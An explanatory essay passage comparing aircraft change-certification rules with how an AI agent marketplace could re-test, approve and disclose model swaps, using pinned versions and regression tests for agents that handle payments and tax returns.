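An approval certifies that a product meets a minimum standard, while a rating estimates how good it is. A marketplace can therefore let Tally keep its access to customers' accounts after a planned swap and still give its work with Sol a separate score. The aircraft rules are the best guide to what the operator must test again, because they cover both kinds of change and allow evidence that is still good to be reused.

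### What a marketplace could borrow

The safety rules require more evidence when more could go wrong. The FAA can even approve a minor change before receiving the supporting data. By the same logic, Tally's operator could correct a typo in the instructions and only need to log the correction, but would have to test a new model before using it to prepare tax returns.

Advance approval is the most useful idea for agents, because it reduces the delay that makes a full reset so damaging. Tally's plan could specify the stored jobs, separate pass marks for routine entries and tax returns, and the model to fall back on if the new one fails. The marketplace would approve the plan once, and the operator could then install any new model the day it passed. Passing would keep Tally in service, but Astra's ratings still wouldn't count as Sol's.

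Most of the rules also require someone to disclose the change, though often only to a regulator. Apple's notice is a better example for agents because customers see it where they choose an app. Tally's listing could give the new model's name, its test results and the date of the swap. The marketplace should require this after every swap, because operators given the choice would mainly announce improvements.

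### Where the comparison fails

Changing an aircraft takes years, while an operator can install a new model in an agent in minutes and reverse the change just as fast. The FAA keeps an application to change a large airliner open for five years. An agent that changed models every ten weeks would go through 26 models in that time. No regulator could review each change by hand at that pace, so automatic tests would have to do most of the reviewing.

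Engineers can also usually say which parts of an aircraft a change affects. A new seat doesn't alter the engines, although the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants manufacturers to check repeatedly for effects they missed. But a new model can simultaneously change how an agent reads an invoice, follows a rule, chooses a tool and writes to a customer, so an operator that changes models to improve bank reconciliation can't safely skip the tests for tax returns.

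The hardest difference to handle is that someone other than an AI agent's operator may change its model. The aircraft rules require whoever proposes a change to apply for the new certificate. But when a model provider points an alias to a new snapshot, it doesn't know all the agents that depend on the alias, and their operators may not know about the change. The provider and operator would therefore have to cooperate to do what an aircraft manufacturer does.

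A marketplace can partly solve this by requiring agents that handle payments or tax returns to use fixed model versions. It could allow aliases for less risky work if the operator tests the agent regularly and reports any change in the snapshot named in the model's responses.
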